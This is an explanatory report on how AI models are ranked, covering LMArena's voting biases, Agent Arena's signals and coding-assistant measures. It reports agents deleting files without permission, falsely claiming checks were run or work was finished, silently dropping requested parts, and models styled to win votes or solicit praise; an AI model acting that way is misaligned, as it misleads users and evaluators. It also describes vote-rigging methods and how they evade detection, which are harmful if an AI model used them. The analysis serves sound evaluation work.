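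### Unequal access to prompts and votes

A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt users send to that model and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from battles and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected that the share of open models was 40.9%, because the paper's figure of under 9% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, since the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

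The concentration arises partly because Arena shows some models far more often than others. On the day it was shown most, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. Weighting the votes can correct the scores for uneven sampling, but smaller developers still receive fewer prompts.

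Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training mix came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. The paper's headline claim of a 112% gain refers to the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

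LMArena rejected the claim because Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that Arena-Hard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from models that weren't trained for this experiment, and it may not hold for models that were. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model with Arena-like prompts, but not how many points the model would gain from human voters.

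The paper also makes an incomplete case that this gain is overfitting, meaning that the models learned the peculiarities of the test. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5% without Arena data, then 64.4% and 65.9% with it. So the Arena data didn't help on a very different test, but it barely hurt. Repeated prompts are more direct evidence. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% appeared in the same or nearly the same form. A developer with one month's prompts therefore has a small part of the following month's test.

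Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, four models competed while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order, because its results came mostly from the first kind of task. Nobody could vote on how it handled the second kind, and weighting can't replace those missing votes. LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, so outsiders can at least see which scores are based on old battles.

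### Tuning a model to the voters

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, according to the announcement as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version for download.

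LMArena responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson quoted by AINews called it a chat-optimised version that the company had experimented with and "that also performs well on LM Arena".

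LMArena then added the downloadable version to the ranking. It ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Picking the luckiest of 27 variants might add 10 or 20 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a difference of thirty places. Most of the difference probably came from the experimental version's writing style.

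One of the two problems in this case was that people saw a score for a model they couldn't get, which Arena can address with rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the models turn out to differ, Arena removes the tested model until it can test the public version.

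Releasing the experimental version would not have solved the other problem, which is that voters may reward presentation as well as usefulness. Voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, and LMArena argues that a leaderboard works as intended when it helps developers find their best models. This is a fair defence if voters preferred the answers because they were more useful. But Arena's later correction for emoji and tone lowered the model's rank, which suggests that part of its appeal was presentation. The rules on identical models don't prevent this, because a developer can train a model to please voters and then release that same model.

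### Dropped and planted votes

The two votes that Huang and colleagues had to remove to change Chatbot Arena's leader were both losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it would have been first. Such upsets have unusual influence because a vote shifts the Bradley–Terry scores in proportion to how unexpected it is. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the loss lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equally strong model would.

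The researchers ran the same check on other platforms and on basketball results, counting how many comparisons they had to remove to change the leader:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
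| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more stable than Chatbot Arena's because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also covered only six models, and a ranking is more stable when the leader is further ahead. Basketball rankings are almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though the winner of each game is clear, so a fragile ranking doesn't necessarily mean that the individual judgments are unreliable. The researchers propose asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and sending specialised questions to qualified people. These measures would reduce the noise, but two equally good models would still be nearly tied.

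An attacker who wants to manipulate the rankings must first work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with Arena's developers, shows that this is easy. Asking "Who are you?" identified the model family more than 90% of the time, but Arena already discarded votes from conversations that revealed a name. The researchers instead collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt and trained a simple classifier on word counts. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier identified the target model more than 95% of the time.

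The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard with 1.7 million real votes. Moving the top model down to second took 557 planted votes, and moving the fifth model up to first took 3,127. Because many battles didn't include the target model, the move from fifth to first took about 206,000 battles in total. Without any defences, the main expense was training the classifier, which the researchers estimated at $440. Arena said in the paper that it knew of no real attempts at such an attack.

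Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use battles in which the target model does not appear, which the first kind of attack wastes. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so an attacker can help a model by voting against the rival just above it, or by voting for weaker models that it has beaten. With 20,000 planted votes, this method raised the target models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who acted only when the target appeared. The gain was still five or six places when the target never appeared in the new battles. According to the paper's summary, an attacker needs only hundreds of votes, but this average is about 2,000 votes per place, and most of the targets were well below the top.

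The two studies tested several defences:

- *Suspending people who repeat themselves.* An attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent leaves a long run of identical responses. Suspending users after 100 in a row removed 80% of that attacker's gain, but an attacker can avoid this by varying the votes.
- *Looking for unusual voting patterns.* A statistical test caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target. It failed when they followed the public ranking in those battles. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast about 20% normal votes reduced detection to 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain.
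- *Publishing a slightly false ranking.* Attackers who copy a leaderboard with added noise give themselves away, but honest readers see the wrong order too.
- *Discarding upsets.* Ignoring votes for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning still left Min and colleagues' attackers with a gain of six or seven places. It would also throw away honest votes that the ranking needs in order to correct its own mistakes.

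None of these defenses stops a patient attacker, so the practical aim is to make an attack expensive. Requiring logins and limiting votes per account force an attacker to obtain many accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts forces the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. By May 2025, LMArena had bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before publication to let staff deal with problems. It also planned to add optional logins.

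### Errors that voters miss

Honest voters can also choose the wrong answer. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written data and evaluations to AI developers, re-examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly said that the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. In another example, voters preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

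Surge AI's examples are convincing, but its 52% disagreement rate is not, because it doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who re-examined them, what standard they used or how it treated ties. If every battle had a clear winner, random voting would produce a disagreement rate of 50%, so Arena's voters would have done slightly worse than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 check in which crowd and experts mostly agreed, even allowing for how easy that test was. Surge AI also gives no evidence for its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

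Surge AI and Arena both have money at stake. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* describes Surge AI as a peer that uses public benchmarks to help sell research, data or evaluations, while Arena's main commercial asset is its leaderboard. Buyers who distrust crowd votes are likely customers for companies that sell expert evaluations.

### Arena's factuality ranking

Arena has since accepted that votes don't always reflect whether an answer is true. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Arena says it takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into individual claims, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job." A system of AI agents then searches the web and gives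 each claim a probability of being true, which Arena adjusts using a set of carefully verified claims.

Arena averages these probabilities for each answer and turns the difference into the result of a "factuality battle":

result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B) / T))

Here p_A and p_B are the two averages, and T is a constant that Arena sets so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If A's claims average 0.95, B's average 0.80 and T is 0.1 (an invented value), the battle counts as 82% of a win for A and 18% of a win for B.

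The rules are different when an answer makes no checkable claims:

| Checkable claims | Result |
|---|---|
| Both answers make them | Formula above |
| Only one does, and they are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one does, and they are false on the whole | Loss for that answer |
| Neither does | Battle doesn't count for factuality |

An answer therefore loses nothing by making no claims, and true claims earn no credit against an opponent that makes none. A model could exploit this by saying as little as possible, but people would vote against such answers. Arena relies on that when it fits one set of scores to both kinds of result, by minimising

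total loss = (1 − w) × loss on human votes + w × loss on factuality results + a small penalty

Each loss is the negative log-likelihood of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the penalty is a standard one that discourages extreme scores. The weight w is 25% by default. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), this is high enough to keep inaccurate models away from the top while still respecting people's preferences. No statistical principle determines the weight, so someone has to decide how much accuracy matters compared with everything else people like in an answer. Users can't yet set the weight themselves, and the factuality ranking was off by default at launch.

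Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims for the launch. Over 1.3 million came from about 130,000 text battles, and over 700,000 came from about 40,000 battles between models with web search. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles, and the average answer contained five. About 87% of the claims in text battles were true. If errors were spread evenly and independently, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false statement. Errors probably cluster, so the share may be lower. Accuracy was lowest in law and government, the area that covers the tenant's question about her rights.

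Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality scores across models and concluded that the two are largely independent. When it gave factuality more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

That weak correlation shows that a high place in the ordinary ranking is poor evidence of factual accuracy. But because it compares models' overall scores, it doesn't show that voters ignore errors they see. People might reliably reject the less accurate of two otherwise similar answers, and the correlation could still be weak if accurate models tended to be duller or less thorough. To test whether voters ignore errors, Arena would need to compare votes and factuality within the same battles, allowing for differences in length, style and helpfulness.

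The new ranking also has limits. Because it averages, a wrong film date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. It also favours an answer with one true claim over an answer with nineteen true claims out of twenty, even if the longer one is more useful. Arena calls the checking "very pedantic". The fact-checkers cover only what they can find on the web, so they can't tell whether a model ran the tests its answer reports.

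### Which faults statistics can repair

Some biases are easy to remove once Arena knows about them. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry regression, as it does for style. This works because Arena knows where each answer appeared and which company's model wrote it. Luck from private testing is just as easy to remove, because Arena knows which votes came in before the developer chose a variant. Planted votes are harder to remove because a careful attacker's votes look like anyone else's.

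Votes alone can't correct for a mistake that voters don't see. If most voters believe a confident but wrong account of tenancy law, a million more votes will only narrow the confidence interval around a misleading score. Arena has to bring in information from outside the vote, as its factuality ranking does. But fact-checkers can't catch every error either. If a model drafts a letter for a tenant and gets the date her boiler broke down wrong, only she can notice, because the date isn't on the web.

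## Ratings, complaints and reactions inside conversations

The tenant could report the wrong date herself by clicking thumbs-down or typing a correction. But most answers in ordinary use get no such reaction, whereas every battle that counts toward Arena's ranking has a vote. The users who do react also aren't a random sample.

### Thumbs and short surveys

In the logs that Hong and colleagues searched, users clicked the dislike button only about once in every 600 sessions. Such a low rate makes the results less precise. The results are also biased, because angry users have a reason to click, while contented users often leave once they have what they came for. The way a model writes can also change how likely each group is to click.

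Suppose model A satisfies 80% of its users and model B satisfies 70%. B ends its answers with a friendly request for feedback, so its satisfied users are three times as likely to click thumbs-up. With invented click rates, 100,000 answers from each model give these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 800 (1% of them) | 2,100 (3% of them) |
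| Dissatisfied users | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 800 (4% of them) | 1,200 (4% of them) |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 50% | 64% |

The ratings put B ahead, although A satisfies more people. Odds make the reason easier to see:

odds of thumbs-up among ratings = odds of satisfaction × (click rate of satisfied users / click rate of dissatisfied users)

For A this gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, and for B it gives 2.33 × 0.75 = 1.75. B comes out ahead because its ratio of click rates is three times A's, which outweighs A's lead in satisfaction. If the ratio had been the same for both models, the ratings would have shown the wrong level of satisfaction but the right order. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct the order, and neither would assigning users to models at random, because the model itself affects who clicks.

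Counting thumbs-down per thousand answers gives 8 for A and 12 for B, which ranks them correctly. But this works only because dissatisfied users click equally often for both models. If B's polite apologies meant that only 2% of its dissatisfied users clicked, its rate would fall to 6 per thousand and it would again look better than A.

A short survey inside the product lets the developer choose whom to ask, for example by showing "Did this solve your problem?" after a random 1% of sessions. The developer then knows how many people ignored the question and can calculate how much their missing answers could change the result. Suppose 1,000 users see the question, 200 answer, and 160 of those are satisfied. The survey result is 80%, but the true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 16%, if everyone who didn't answer was dissatisfied, to 96%, if they were all satisfied. With 600 answers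 and the same 80% result, the range narrows to between 48% and 88%. Asking fewer people and following up with those who don't answer is therefore often better than running a larger survey that most people ignore. A question at the end of a session also misses anyone who gave up earlier.

Some products make requests for feedback harder to skip. Arena (2026) asks users of its Agent Mode, in which an AI agent carries out a whole task, to either give feedback on a finished task or choose "keep working" before they continue. This probably raises the response rate, but some people will click whatever lets them continue fastest.

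Even if every user gave a rating, the developer wouldn't know the reason for each one. The tenant might click thumbs-down because the letter has the wrong date, because the model refused to invent an earlier complaint, or because the letter sounds rude. Suppose a model receives six thumbs-down per thousand answers for errors, one for refusals and three for tone. A new version makes half as many errors but refuses more often, and the counts become three, five and three. The total rises from ten to eleven. Whether the new version is worse depends on whether the refusals were right, which the developer can't tell from the ratings. A menu of reasons would help separate these cases, but some of the few people who click won't fill it in.

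### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Users who ignore the rating buttons may still react in their next message by rephrasing the question, correcting a mistake, saying thank you or asking for a human. The documentation of Plano, a software product for AI agents, lists gratitude, confirmation and success as signs of satisfaction. Its signs of disengagement are requests for human support, complaints, and messages saying the user is quitting. Plano uses the signs of satisfaction to pick out example sessions, not to score quality.

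A developer who does want a score usually needs a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. People read a sample of conversations and label each user message, for example as a correction, a rephrasing, thanks or none of these. Two people label some of the same messages to see how often they agree.
2. The developer trains a classifier on the labels, or writes instructions that tell a language model how to apply them.
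3. The developer tests the classifier on other labelled conversations, recording how many complaints it catches and how many harmless messages it flags.
4. The classifier labels the remaining logs.
5. The developer calculates a rate of complaints or thanks for each model.

Language models made this much easier. In 2024 Lin, Neville and colleagues introduced SPUR in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*. In this method, a language model reads labelled conversations and explains why each user was satisfied or dissatisfied. It condenses the explanations into a list of criteria, then scores new conversations on each one. The researchers found SPUR more accurate than classifiers based on embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. Developers can also see which criteria produced a score. In the same year Don-Yehiya, Choshen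 and Abend found explicit feedback in up to 30% of the chats they labelled by hand for *Naturally Occurring Feedback Is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They then automatically extracted hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations.

A classifier's mistakes can distort a comparison in much the same way as unequal click rates. If c is the true share of messages that are complaints, h is the share of complaints that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, then

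share of messages flagged = c × h + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 5% of the messages to model A and 4% of those to model B are complaints. A classifier that catches 80% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of other messages will flag 8.75% of A's messages and 8% of B's. The order is right, although more than half of the flags are mistakes. But if the classifier wrongly flags only 4% of A's other messages, A's total falls to 7.8%, and A seems to receive fewer complaints than B. The error rates could differ like this if B often offers a choice of drafts and the classifier mistakes "no, the other one" for a correction. A developer therefore needs to test the classifier separately on each model's conversations.

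The classifier also has no reply to classify when a user leaves. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, used a collection of about 20,000 conversations, around 6,000 of which had no second message from the user. Even in longer conversations, the last answer gets no reply. The tenant may have left because she was happy with the letter or because she decided to write it herself.

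Kleine Buening and colleagues used the remaining conversations to train models without classifying the messages at all. In their example, a user asks for a "YES or NO" answer to whether water is wet, receives "YES, water is wet", and complains that she asked for only one word. The method shows the complaint to the model and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each part of the original answer. For each token, the training signal is

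log P(token, given the conversation and the complaint) − log P(token, given the conversation alone)

Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and tokens with a negative value less likely. It does not require a separate judgement of whether the user was satisfied.

After training on about 50,000 such exchanges, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved on every reported benchmark. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has an AI judge compare answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard prompts, mostly in mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that training on the content of users' feedback helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones, and that the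 value of the feedback depended largely on the quality of the user's first prompt.

These results show that users' next messages contain useful information, but not that these messages can rank models fairly. A signal that is right only somewhat more often than it is wrong can help with training, but it isn't enough for ranking, because the models can end up in the wrong order if the errors fall more heavily on one than another.

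An AI judge may also not give the same answer twice. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska had three AI models repeatedly rate users' emotions and other states in call-centre conversations (*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, 2026). Only 31 of 213 measures met the study's criteria for reliability. Some measures were too unstable to interpret for a single conversation but became stable when averaged.

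A standard formula shows how this can happen. If r is the reliability of one rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the reliability of the average of k repeated ratings is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.4, a single rating is mostly noise, but the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.87. The models in the study are now old, and a caller's mood is harder to judge than whether a user has corrected a date, but the results are still a good reason to check a single inferred rating before acting on it. A reliable rating can also be wrong, because a judge that always mistakes politeness for satisfaction will make the same mistake in every run.

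### The five signals in Agent Arena

On 4 June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents that combines ratings, messages and software logs. In Agent Mode, a user works with one unnamed model, which can search the web, write files and run bash commands. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research, planning, and work with images or video, at 10% to 11% each.

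The ranking compares "orchestrators", the main models that decide which tools to use. At launch it had five signals:

| Signal | Source | How Arena scored it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | User's clicks | The user's last approval or disapproval of the task |
| Praise vs. complaint | User's messages | A success if explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints |
| Steerability | User's messages | A success if the user accepts the fix after a correction, a failure if she rejects it or gives up |
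| Bash recovery | Software environment | The number of further commands until one works after an error by the agent, with a penalty for giving up |
| Tool hallucination | Software environment | A failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist |

The clicks are elicited signals and the messages are behavioural ones. Users also downloaded files more than 50,000 times that week, but downloads weren't among the five signals.

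The two signals from the software environment don't depend on anyone's opinion, since a mistyped command fails whether or not the user likes the agent. But they cover only part of the work. Just 41.1% of sessions used bash, and a command can run without an error and still do the wrong thing.

### From sessions to one score

Arena picks a model at random for each session, so demanding users and hard tasks fall evenly on all the models, apart from chance. Some models have a higher chance of selection than others, and Arena corrects for this by giving each session a weight:

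w = q / p

Here p is the probability that Arena would pick this model for this session, and q is its probability in a fixed baseline, usually one in which every model is equally likely. If Y is the outcome of a session, such as 1 for a confirmed success and 0 for a failure, then the estimated effect of model m is

effect of m = (sum of w × Y over m's sessions) / (sum of w over m's sessions) − (sum of w × Y over all sessions) / (sum of w over all sessions)

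Statisticians call this estimator self-normalised because it divides each weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions. This keeps each average within the range of the outcomes, even if a few sessions have very large weights.

Suppose three models share 1,000 sessions:

| Model | Probability of selection | Sessions | Weight per session | Total weight | Confirmed success | Effect, in points |
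|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 500 | 0.67 | 333 | 60% | +10 |
| Y | 30% | 300 | 1.11 | 333 | 50% | 0 |
| Z | 20% | 200 | 1.67 | 333 | 40% | −10 |

The weighted average success rate is 50%. Without weights it would be 53%, because X ran half the sessions, and the effects would be +7, −3 and −13. Here the weights change the zero point but not the gaps between models. They can also change the gaps if the probabilities vary over time. For example, if Arena showed X mostly in a week of easy tasks, X's sessions from harder weeks would get more weight. Arena also gives recent sessions extra weight and publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate.

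Arena calculates these effects separately for each signal and then takes their plain average. With invented effects for two other models, the result looks like this:

| Signal | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | +4 | +6 |
| Praise vs. complaint | 0 | +12 |
| Steerability | +2 | +3 |
| Bash recovery | +8 | −3 |
| Tool hallucination | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +3.0 | +3.6 |

W ranks higher mainly because its users praised it so often, although V did better on both signals from the software environment. Even when the signals have equal weights, the one on which models differ most has the largest effect on the order.

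At launch, GPT 5.5 (High) came first on Arena's "net improvement" score with +10.7%, ahead of a version of Claude Opus 4.7 with +9.5%, while Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%. A model can raise this score by finishing more tasks or by recovering faster from mistyped commands, so the separate signals are more useful to a buyer who cares about only one of these.

### How Arena changed the signals

Random assignment makes the models' sessions comparable at the start, but two of the original signals used only sessions in which something had gone wrong, and that depended partly on the model. Suppose one model makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 5 of them after a correction, while another makes 30 in 100 turns and fixes 21. The second model scores higher on the original Steerability signal (70% versus 50%), even though it leaves 9 mistakes unfixed and the first leaves 5.

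Arena acknowledged this problem and changed the signal on 30 September 2026. Steerability now covers every turn that Arena can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections count more than a single correction that the model resolves immediately.

Bash recovery had the same flaw, because a model that never made an error got no credit. On 12 October, Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command. Arena also began using an AI judge instead of simple rules to detect failures. The rules had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had missed errors hidden inside combined commands. The new signal probably detects errors better, but it depends partly on the judge's opinion.

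Arena made its latest changes on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Arena's changelog. Arena renamed Confirmed Success as Task Completion without changing how it measures it, and retired Tool Hallucination because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. It left the other definitions unchanged. The overall ranking, now called the Agent Arena Index, covered more than 10.9 million sessions by then. Arena also added six narrower indexes for agentic work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering.

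Tool Hallucination no longer separated the best models, which was a good reason to drop it. But removing it gives users' reactions more weight, because they now supply three of the four signals instead of three of five. In the example above, V's average rises to 3.5 and W's to 4.5, so W's lead grows from 0.6 points to 1.0 even though neither model has changed.

Arena also anchored the scores to a fixed set of established models. Before this, a strong newcomer lowered everyone else's score. For example, adding a model with a 70% success rate to X, Y and Z would have raised the average from 50% to 55% and reduced X's effect from +10 to +5. With X, Y and Z as anchors, X stays at +10. Anchoring doesn't change the order of the models, but it makes scores easier to compare over time.

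Arena's help page, updated the same day, doesn't fully match the changelog. It still says that adding new models shifts every model's scores, defines Steerability by the response to a correction, and in one place defines Bash Reliability by the number of retries. The changelog is probably the better guide because it dates the changes and gives reasons for most of them.

### What random assignment leaves in

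When people choose their own model, the one with a reputation for difficult work gets the hardest tasks and may receive more complaints. Random assignment removes this bias, except that Arena sometimes switches models mid-session if a response is likely to fail. Counting such a session toward the first model hides part of its failure, while counting it toward the second means judging that model on a task that had already gone wrong.

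Random assignment also doesn't prevent a model from getting more praise without doing better work. Suppose two models each complete 70 out of 100 tasks well. With the first, 20% of satisfied users write praise and 40% of dissatisfied users complain, so 14 tasks get praise and 12 get complaints. The second model ends every task by asking "How does this look?", and 40% of its satisfied users respond with praise, so 28 tasks get praise and 12 still get complaints.

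If Arena ignores tasks without praise or complaints, the first model scores 54% on this signal and the second 70%. If it counts those tasks as failures, the scores are 14% and 28%. The second model therefore gains 14 to 16 points on this signal, or about 4 points on the average of all four signals, without doing better work. The top two models at launch were 1.2 points apart.

These numbers are invented, and how much real models gain this way is an open question. Arena's method could help answer it, because Arena designed it to randomise other parts of an agent too, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Arena could tell the same model to invite feedback in some sessions and not in others. If praise rose while independent checks of the finished work showed no improvement, Arena would know how much of the signal came from the invitation.

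Steerability may also reward too much agreement. Users decide whether an agent has corrected its mistake, so an agent that correctly refuses a change gets no credit unless the user comes to agree. In the launch data, Arena found that agents sounded firm or assertive after 26% of corrections but declined to make the change in only 2.7% of cases and argued that the user was wrong in 1.4%. Making the change is often right, since users usually know what they want.

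Users can also approve work without noticing what is missing. When a request had several parts, agents completed all of them 58% of the time, left a part incomplete 34% of the time and dropped one without saying so 8% of the time. On 8 October, Arena (2026) introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. It measures unauthorised actions, false claims about what the user said or chose, and false claims that work is finished. In some sessions, agents deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

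This index originally relied on users' objections to detect failures. On 17 November, Arena began having AI judges from several labs read every sampled session in full, including the agent's tool calls, and counting a failure only when most of the judges agreed. Releasebot reproduces one of Arena's examples, in which a user asks for slides that include everything in her notes and the agent's slides cover seven of the eight points. The judges count this as a failure even if she never complains.

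Measured failure rates rose for most models, partly because Arena also tightened its rules for borderline cases, but the ranking stayed broadly the same. Counting users' objections had therefore underestimated how often agents fail, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. As in the thumbs example, a bias does little harm to a ranking when it affects every model equally. But a ranking based on objections could still favor a model that is unusually good at making unfinished work look complete. Arena keeps the Alignment Index separate from the Agent Arena Index, which penalizes such work little unless users notice it.

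## Accepted code, edits and market share as evidence of quality

A user of Agent Arena can approve unfinished work because nothing forces her to notice what is missing. A programmer is less likely to do so, since code with a missing part often fails when she runs it. A coding assistant also works inside the file, so its maker can record whether she inserted a suggestion, how she changed it and whether it was still there ten minutes later. A chatbot's developer usually can't see what a user does with a letter after she pastes it into an email. Because bad code makes more work for the programmer later, her decision to keep a suggestion is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up. But it only reflects problems she noticed while the maker was still tracking the code.

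### Three measures of one suggestion

Makers of coding assistants can calculate three simple measures from these records:

- *Acceptance rate* is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers insert into their code.
- *Edit distance* here is the fewest single-character changes between the suggestion and the text the programmer kept.
- *Code survival* is the share of accepted suggestions that remain in the file after a set time.

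In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. They checked each accepted suggestion after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes, recording whether it was unchanged and whether it was "mostly unchanged", meaning an edit distance below 33%.

The three measures can disagree about a single line. Imagine a programmer building a tool that tells tenants whether they can claim compensation, which the rules allow after 14 or more days without heating. The assistant suggests `if days > 14:`, which wrongly excludes the fourteenth day. She accepts it, and then one of four things happens:

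| What she does next | Edit distance after 10 minutes | Unchanged? | Mostly unchanged? | Bug fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the line alone | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes ">" to ">=" | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Renames "days" to "days_without_heating" | 16 | No | No | No |
| Drops the whole feature an hour later | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

Acceptance is the same in every row. The suggestion scores best on the other measures when she never notices the bug, and a cosmetic name change counts as an edit sixteen times as large as the bug fix. The result in the last row also depends on when the maker checks, because the line is still there after ten minutes but not after a day.

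Another weakness of acceptance rates is that they depend on which suggestions the product shows. Copilot users in the 2022 study accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw, or 270 out of every 1,000. If Copilot had withheld the 400 least promising ones, and users would have accepted 30 of those, the rate would have risen to 40% (240 out of 600) with no change to the model. Programmers might prefer to see fewer suggestions, but comparing two products' acceptance rates partly measures how often each one interrupts.

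### What the early studies compared

Ziegler and colleagues tested which usage measure best predicted whether programmers felt productive. They emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the average of twelve survey answers, at 0.24, and every measure of whether accepted code survived had a lower one. They concluded that acceptance rate is suitable for coarse monitoring of a system, but that finer questions need other methods.

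A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people's answers. It also comes from comparing users of one product. Users who accept more suggestions tend to feel more productive, but this doesn't show that a model with a higher acceptance rate makes the same person more productive.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested that second question directly. They gave 243 participants, mostly students, 35 minutes to work through coding tasks. They assigned most of them at random to a model, either as autocomplete or as a chat assistant, or to no AI help at all. The results for the three autocomplete models show how the measures came apart:

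| | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 34B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Time per task compared with no AI, autocomplete and chat users combined | 10 seconds longer | 64 seconds shorter | 78 seconds shorter |

Participants finished tasks faster with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one, even though they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. The suggestions they accepted from the larger model also stayed in their code more often over the next minute. For these two models, whether accepted code stayed in place was therefore a better guide to working speed than the acceptance rate.

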